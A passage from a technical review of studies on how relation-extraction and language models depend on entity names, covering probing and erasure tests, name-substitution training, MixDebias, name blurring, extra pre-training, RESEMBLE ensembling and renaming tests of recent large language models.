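None of these studies tested whether a fine-tuned model uses syntax to tell the lender from the borrower. A correct answer on a role swap doesn't show that it does, even when a probe finds syntax in the model. The model may have compared the order of the names in the two sentences, and the probe may have found information that the classifier never uses.

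A convincing test would need a model that already gets most role swaps right, including pairs with different wording, such as "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall". The tester would train a probe to find the grammatical subject and remove that information from the vectors of both names with LEACE. The same removal on control pairs, where the names keep their roles and some other word changes the meaning, would show whether it damages the model in general. These are invented results for a model that would score 50% by guessing:

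| Role swaps, before and after | Control pairs, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% → 52% | 90% → 89% | The model uses the information |
| 85% → 60% | 90% → 62% | The removal damaged the vectors |
| 85% → 84% | 90% → 89% | The model uses something else, or has a copy that a linear method can't remove |

Even the first result could reflect position rather than syntax, because the subject usually comes first. The test should therefore include sentences like "It was Peyton that Kendall lent a bicycle to", where the subject is the second name. If the removal has the same effect there, a rule based on which name comes first can't explain the effect.

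It would be even better to reverse the information than to remove it. Subtracting the projection twice turns a vector to the other side of the probe's boundary:

h′ = h − 2 (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier example, this changes (5, 0) into (1.4, −4.8), and w · h from 3 to −3. Applying it to both names in "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" should make the model treat Peyton as the lender, although the words stay the same. If the model uses this information, it should no longer call the sentence a paraphrase of "Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall". Applying the same change to "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle" should make the model call that sentence a paraphrase.

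Such an experiment might not give the same answer for every model. Agarwal and colleagues mention that when Tucker, Qian and Levy changed what a probe had found in a model's vectors, the model's behaviour changed in predictable ways, but not with every model or every probe.

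## Whether changes in training, scale or design remove the weakness

A remedy that changes only pre-training or only fine-tuning also tests the explanations for the trouble with names. Better fine-tuning examples should fix most of the trouble if skewed task data cause it, but they should help much less if pre-training left the model without a usable representation of names.

### Training on replaced names

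The simplest remedy is to add copies of the training examples with different names in them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, tried this with BERT-base on two datasets. They used the CheckList software to replace names with others of the same type, for example changing New York City to Yaletown in a sentence about where an actor lived. In a second set of copies, they kept the names and replaced words between them with similar ones, such as "Station" with "Stop". They chose the replacements at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones. They checked 200 of the new sentences by hand, and only two had a wrong label.

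| Training data | Wiki80, original | Wiki80, new names | Wiki80, new context | TACRED, original | TACRED, new names | TACRED, new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 86.2 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| New names added | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| New context added | 85.7 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| Both added | 85.7 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

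BERT scored 7.8 points lower on Wiki80 and 9.7 points lower on TACRED when the names were replaced with new ones. Replacing context words lowered its score less on both datasets. After training on replaced names, it scored about the same with new names as with the original ones.

On Wiki80, the extra training barely lowered the score on the original sentences. On TACRED, the gap closed partly because that score fell by 3.2 points, from 67.5. Li and colleagues write that the extra training also improved results on the original test sets, but every version in their table scores lower there. Some of the earlier TACRED score probably came from links between names and labels, which the new examples break, so the drop need not mean that BERT got worse at reading.

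He and colleagues developed this idea further in a method called MixDebias. For each training example, it makes a copy with other names of the same type, taken from elsewhere in the training data, and runs the model on both. If the model gives relation r a probability of P(r) for the original and P′(r) for the copy, the training adds a penalty:

penalty = ½ Σᵣ P(r) ln(P(r) / P′(r)) + ½ Σᵣ P′(r) ln(P′(r) / P(r))

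The penalty is zero if the new names don't change the model's predicted probabilities. If the probabilities for two labels change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6), it is about 0.65. A second part of MixDebias gives less weight to examples that the model seems to solve from the names. It estimates how much the model relies on them by comparing the probability of the correct label with and without the names in the input.

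He and colleagues tested MixDebias on DREB, their version of TACRED with less revealing names. They replaced the names with others of the same type from Wikidata and used GPT-2 to pick the most natural-sounding sentence from several candidates. DREB has the same mix of labels as the original test set, so a model can't raise its score just by predicting relations more often.

| Version | LUKE, TACRED | LUKE, DREB | IRE, TACRED | IRE, DREB |
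|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| MixDebias | 69.9 | 62.4 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| MixDebias without the penalty | 69.7 | 45.8 | 71.3 | 52.6 |
| MixDebias without the reweighting | 69.7 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 70.2 |

With MixDebias, IRE loses only 2 points on DREB instead of 20. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the penalty, which trains the model on replaced names. CoRE, which corrects the predictions of an already trained model, raised IRE's score only to 55.0. The main drawback of MixDebias is the extra computation during training, because the model has to process at least two versions of every example.

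This result is strong evidence that pre-training is not the main problem. The models started from the same pre-trained weights as before and were fine-tuned without outside text, and the test names came from a different source than the training names. IRE must therefore already have had most of what it needed to treat an unfamiliar name as just another person or company.

LUKE improved less and still lost 7.5 points on DREB. Unlike LUKE, IRE receives the type of each name as part of its input. LUKE may therefore still have trouble recognising what kind of thing an unfamiliar name refers to. If so, poor representations would explain less of the loss. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

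Mensah and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested simply substituting names in training as a baseline for their own method. Substitution lowered LUKE's score on new names in TACRED from 63.8 to 60.3 and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged, at 61.2. Both models also lost about four points on the original names. The lack of a penalty can't fully explain this, since Li and colleagues didn't use one either. Substitution can evidently fix most of the problem, but it doesn't always. The studies differ in their models, test names and substitution methods, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

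### What the extra examples teach

One objection to this evidence is that a model may learn only the kind of change it sees in training. Two other experiments by Li and colleagues show how this can happen.

In the first, they found the one or two words that most influenced BERT's prediction, such as "lived in", and replaced them with a placeholder. Without those words, the sentence no longer stated the relation, so the correct label became "no relation". BERT scored only 32.6 with one word hidden, because it usually still predicted a relation. After training on similar examples, it scored 89.0. But in training the placeholder always came with the label "no relation", so a model could get every test example right by giving that answer whenever the placeholder appeared.

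The second experiment used an automated attack that replaces words with synonyms or other names until the prediction changes. The attack reduced BERT's TACRED score from 67.5 to 37.7. After training on attacked sentences, BERT scored 72.1 on such sentences but only 65.9 on the originals. The attack shouldn't make a sentence easier to understand, so BERT had probably learned to recognise traces of it.

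However, the results in the first table suggest that some of what BERT learned was more general. Training on new context words raised its score on new names from 78.4 to 83.2 on Wiki80 and from 57.8 to 61.6 on TACRED. Training on new names helped with new context words at least as much as training on new context words did. Each kind of training may have helped with the other partly because the same software made both kinds of change.

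Masking some of the names in training seems to improve the use of context without removing the links between names and labels. When Li and colleagues masked half of the names in TACRED's training data, BERT's score on test sentences with masked names rose from 36.6 to 55.8, and its score on the original sentences rose slightly, from 67.5 to 67.9. On examples where the names alone had led to a wrong answer, its score rose from 57.4 to 61.5. Its score when given only the names stayed at 42.9. In a related task, classifying biomedical articles by type of study, *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found that masking in training reduced the loss in performance from replaced concepts more than training on adversarial examples did.

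A more serious limit is that these methods reward a model for giving the same answer when the names change. A model can do that by ignoring names, which would make undersensitivity worse. None of these studies tested one-sided changes or role swaps after the training. The evidence on those comes from retraining models on examples of such changes, which worked well on PAWS but gave conflicting results in the two versions of the experiment by Mitra and colleagues.

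### Blurring the names

The method that Mensah and colleagues propose makes a name's identity less precise before the model processes the sentence. A small network turns the starting vector x of each piece of a name into an average μ and a spread σ. The method then draws a random vector z around that average and mixes it with the original:

z = μ + σε
x′ = (1 − β)x + βz

ε is random noise, and β was 0.5 in the main experiments, so half of the original vector remained. Other words keep their usual vectors. An extra term in the training loss pulls μ towards 0 and σ towards 1, which limits how much information about the name z can carry. The model can still learn to keep some details of a name if they help enough with the task.

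| Dataset | Model | Original names, before → after | New names, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (general) | LUKE | 71.1 → 70.4 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| TACRED (general) | RoBERTa | 70.8 → 70.7 | 61.5 → 67.2 |
| REFinD (finance) | LUKE | 75.0 → 75.4 | 73.4 → 74.8 |
| REFinD (finance) | RoBERTa | 75.1 → 75.4 | 72.7 → 74.4 |
| BioRED (biomedicine) | LUKE | 56.9 → 61.2 | 51.8 → 58.7 |
| BioRED (biomedicine) | RoBERTa | 57.7 → 63.0 | 47.9 → 52.5 |

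On TACRED, blurring roughly halved the drop in score that new names caused for LUKE and cut it by almost two-thirds for RoBERTa, while only slightly lowering their scores on the original names. On BioRED, blurring improved RoBERTa's score slightly more with the original names than with new ones, so the improvement there can't come mainly from less reliance on names.

Without blurring, the same pre-trained LUKE lost 7.3 points with new names on TACRED but only 1.6 on REFinD. The task data must therefore strongly influence how much a model depends on names. But blurring interferes with both the links learned in fine-tuning and the facts stored in pre-training, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

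### Changing the pre-training

Peng and colleagues tested the other possibility by giving BERT an additional stage of pre-training. They took 867,278 Wikipedia sentences that mention two linked entities and looked up the relation between them in Wikidata. "SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk" and a sentence about Bill Gates as co-founder of Microsoft count as a matching pair, because both founders and their companies have the same relation in the database. The model learns to give matching sentences similar vectors. If x_A and x_B are the vectors of a matching pair and the xᵢ are those of sentences with other relations, the loss is

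loss = −log [ exp(x_A · x_B) / (exp(x_A · x_B) + Σᵢ exp(x_A · xᵢ)) ]

The procedure masks each name with a probability of 70%, so that the model can't just memorise which names go together. Masking every name would stop it from learning anything about their types. BERT also keeps predicting masked words so that it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. The extra training took about 12 hours on four graphics cards.

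| Share of TACRED training data | Input | BERT | After extra pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Context and names | 21.1 | 48.5 |
| 1% | Context only | 16.7 | 39.3 |
| 1% | Names only | 22.0 | 35.0 |
| 100% | Context and names | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| 100% | Context only | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| 100% | Names only | 46.6 | 45.0 |

With 1% of the training data, the extra pre-training stage more than doubled the score, so a model with only ordinary pre-training still has a lot to learn during fine-tuning about how sentences express relations. With all of the data, the gain shrank to 1.2 points. It should have been larger if a general lack of suitable pre-training were limiting BERT on TACRED.

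The experiment is less informative about names. With little data, the extra stage also improved predictions from names alone, so it didn't simply make the model rely less on them. Some sentences may also have been wrongly matched, since a sentence can mention Musk and SpaceX without stating who founded the company. Most importantly, Peng and colleagues didn't replace any names in the test data, so their scores show that the model became better at relation extraction but not whether it became more stable when names change. Span masking, the other change to pre-training tested on this problem, helped mainly with very unfamiliar names.

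### Averaging over familiar names

*What's in a Name?* proposes a remedy that requires no new training at all. Its method, RESEMBLE, makes copies of an input in which a familiar name replaces the original one, runs the model on each and combines the answers. For companies, the familiar names were Microsoft, Nasdaq and IBM. If x is the original input, x₁ to xₘ are the copies, and a is the probability that the software identified the name and its type correctly, the score of answer y is proportional to

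(1 − a) P(y | x) + a [P(y | x) · P(y | x₁) · … · P(y | xₘ)]^(1/(m+1))

Suppose the model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.4 with the original company and 0.9 with Microsoft, and the software identifies the original name as a company with 100% confidence. The combined scores are √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 for "paraphrase" and √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 for "not a paraphrase". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "paraphrase" has a probability of 0.71, so the answer changes from "not a paraphrase" to "paraphrase". The full method also lowers the confidence of the original prediction before combining it with the others, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

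These are the results with a single familiar name:

| Task | Original names | Random names | Worst names | Best names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 84.8 → 85.2 | 85.5 → 85.5 | 79.9 → 82.7 | 90.0 → 86.9 |
| Grammar correction | 50.9 → 51.8 | 50.0 → 51.5 | 36.5 → 47.1 | 58.3 → 55.4 |
| Coreference resolution | 76.5 → 76.9 | 76.4 → 76.8 | 60.9 → 68.3 | 87.9 → 82.6 |

The gap in performance between the worst and best names shrank by about half in coreference resolution and by more than half in the other two tasks. Using three familiar names instead of one made little difference, so the model needs to run only twice per input.

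The gains for the worst names are less impressive than they look, because the worst and best sets seem to come from the search against plain BERT. Any method that changes some of BERT's answers will tend to improve scores on the worst set and lower them on the best one. A new search against RESEMBLE would probably find other harmful names. With random names, scores improved by 1.5 points at most.

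RESEMBLE also works only where the identity of the name shouldn't matter. In "she moved to Georgia", it would remove information that the model needs. It can't fix role swaps either, because putting a familiar name in both sentences doesn't change who lends and who borrows. Since it changes neither stage of training, it also doesn't show which stage causes the weakness.

### Newer relation extraction systems

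*Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of relation extraction systems under name replacement. It uses twelve altered versions of TACRED's test data, which replace the first name, the second name or both in four ways. In "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", the replacement for Leonardo might be Michelangelo, who appears in the same role in another sentence about a creator; Barack Obama, who has the same type but comes from a sentence with a different relation; something of another type, such as the company Stratolaunch; or a mask. The table shows F1 scores with both names replaced.

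| System | Original | Names from the same relation | Names of the same type | Names of a different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.0 | 64.9 | 57.3 | 31.7 |
| IRE | 72.0 | 63.3 | 48.4 | 15.5 |
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 39.8 | 35.1 | 22.9 |
| UniST | 75.5 | 47.5 | 35.7 | 8.3 |
| SuRE | 74.8 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 8.1 |

Two models from 2022 approach relation extraction differently. UniST compares the text with descriptions of the relations, and SuRE treats the task as summarisation. They had the highest scores on the original data, but their scores fell far more than LUKE's when the names changed. A newer design and a better benchmark score evidently don't guarantee stability.

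Nolano and colleagues report an average loss of 48.5%, but this average includes results on masked sentences and on sentences such as "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall", which would also make a human reader hesitate. The original scores come from the full test set of 15,509 examples, while the altered sentences come from the 6,277 examples in which both names have Wikidata entries. If those examples are harder, the new names do not account for all of the loss.

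The difference between the third and fourth columns doesn't have this problem, because both start from the same sentences. Every system did better when the new names came from sentences with the same relation, with gaps ranging from about 5 points for SpanBERT to 15 for IRE. A system that used only a name's type should score about the same in both cases. This suggests that the systems associate particular names with particular relations, though it can't show whether they learned this in fine-tuning or pre-training.

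When the systems failed, they mostly predicted "no relation", by far the most common label in the training data. Two people or companies can always be unrelated, so these errors don't show that the models ignore entity types. Nolano and colleagues see them as evidence that the models do, because the label doesn't match the relations that hold between entities of those types.

No one appears to have published a name-replacement test of ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT released in December 2024, or of its successors, so it is unknown whether better training data and a newer design have made these encoders more stable. The older models still matter in practice. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) uses two leading systems for finding relations across whole documents, both built on models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

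Other recent tests suggest that the weakness depends on the task. *FLUKE* (2025) applied many kinds of small changes to the inputs of BERT and several other models. In named entity recognition, the most revealing change was to the geographical origin of the names. Every model recognised names from some places better than names from others. In coreference resolution, the models were sensitive to quite different changes. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) tested models that find names in medical records so that the names can be removed. Replacing one set of names with another didn't significantly reduce the share of names found. The way a name was written mattered more, and initials caused the largest drop for the model trained on hospital records.

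### Large language models

Large language models can classify text without fine-tuning on labelled examples of the task. If names still affect their answers, fine-tuning labels can't be the only cause of the weakness.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested 16 open-weight models with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and a list of countries. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a gap for the name. One describes a policy plan by X whose funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification". The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria. For each name e and sentence j, they computed the model's average rating s from the probabilities of the labels, with favourable labels counting for more, and standardised it:

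δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ is the average rating of all names in that sentence, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of those ratings. A name's bias score is the average of δ over the sentences. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26, while Google scored +0.82 and the Venezuelan state oil company −0.59.

The base models, which hadn't been fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed the same preferences as the instruction-tuned ones, but more strongly. The average size of the bias was 0.432 for base models and 0.346 after instruction tuning. This is good evidence that pre-training alone can create associations strong enough to influence a classification.

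Bias scores were also somewhat higher in larger models than in smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076), but larger models might just rank the names more consistently. The audit standardises ratings, so it measures how consistently a model favours a name, not how much difference the name makes. Ratings of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for three names become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, although the names matter far more in the second case. When Shwartz and colleagues swapped names in questions for BERT-style models, fewer of the larger model's answers changed, though they compared only two sizes of RoBERTa.

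Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test GPT or Gemini models. Three recent studies that renamed characters in films or fiction tested some of the strongest current systems and got mixed results.

| Study | Models | Effect of new names |
|---|---|---|
| *STAGE* (2026) | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B | Small declines for all four, none clearly different from zero |
| *CineSubBench* (2026) | Five models | Declines for all five, clearly different from zero only for GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.48) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (−0.35) |
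| *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B and a base model | Losses of 3.5 to 9.7 points, largest for Qwen3.8-Max |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their numbers can't be compared with each other or with BERT's. Almost all the effects were losses, but they seem much smaller than the worst cases for BERT-style models. No study tested for the most harmful name, so the fair comparison is with BERT's results on random names, where the losses were often small too. Renaming a film character can also remove a clue to which film it is. A model that has memorized the plot then has to rely on the text, which is a different problem from misreading it.

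Sometimes the task requires knowledge about the names. In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), models had to correct errors in a table of hospitals. When made-up syllables replaced the names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for repairing the columns that identify each hospital fell from 0.88 to 0.16. It still detected errors in those columns with a score of 0.73, and its repair scores in other columns stayed above 0.9. A model can restore an arbitrary hospital number only if it knows which hospital the number belongs to, which is impossible when the hospital is invented. The drop therefore shows how much the original score depended on memory, rather than a failure to handle unfamiliar names.

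A model's score can fall after renaming for reasons other than reliance on memory. *ALIAS* (2026) renamed parts of software specifications and found that Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers fell by about a third. Much of the fall came from 78 tasks in which the grading program required a name that the instructions never mentioned. The model could sometimes guess the original name, but not a random replacement.

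Removing names can improve or worsen a model's performance. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names with placeholders in eleven benchmarks and tested five older models. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a benchmark that requires combining information from several sources. Several models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The paper suggests that the names in those questions had triggered false associations. If so, the same trade-off appears in relation extraction, where a name can be either useful evidence or a distraction.

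Task-specific training may help large language models as it helped BERT-style ones. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, only the model trained for the task kept its accuracy. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides training data with substituted names to teach models to answer from the passage instead of from memory. It leaves tests of open models such as Llama and Qwen to future work. Some of its examples are also implausible, like a person born in a city outside the United States but "in Illinois".
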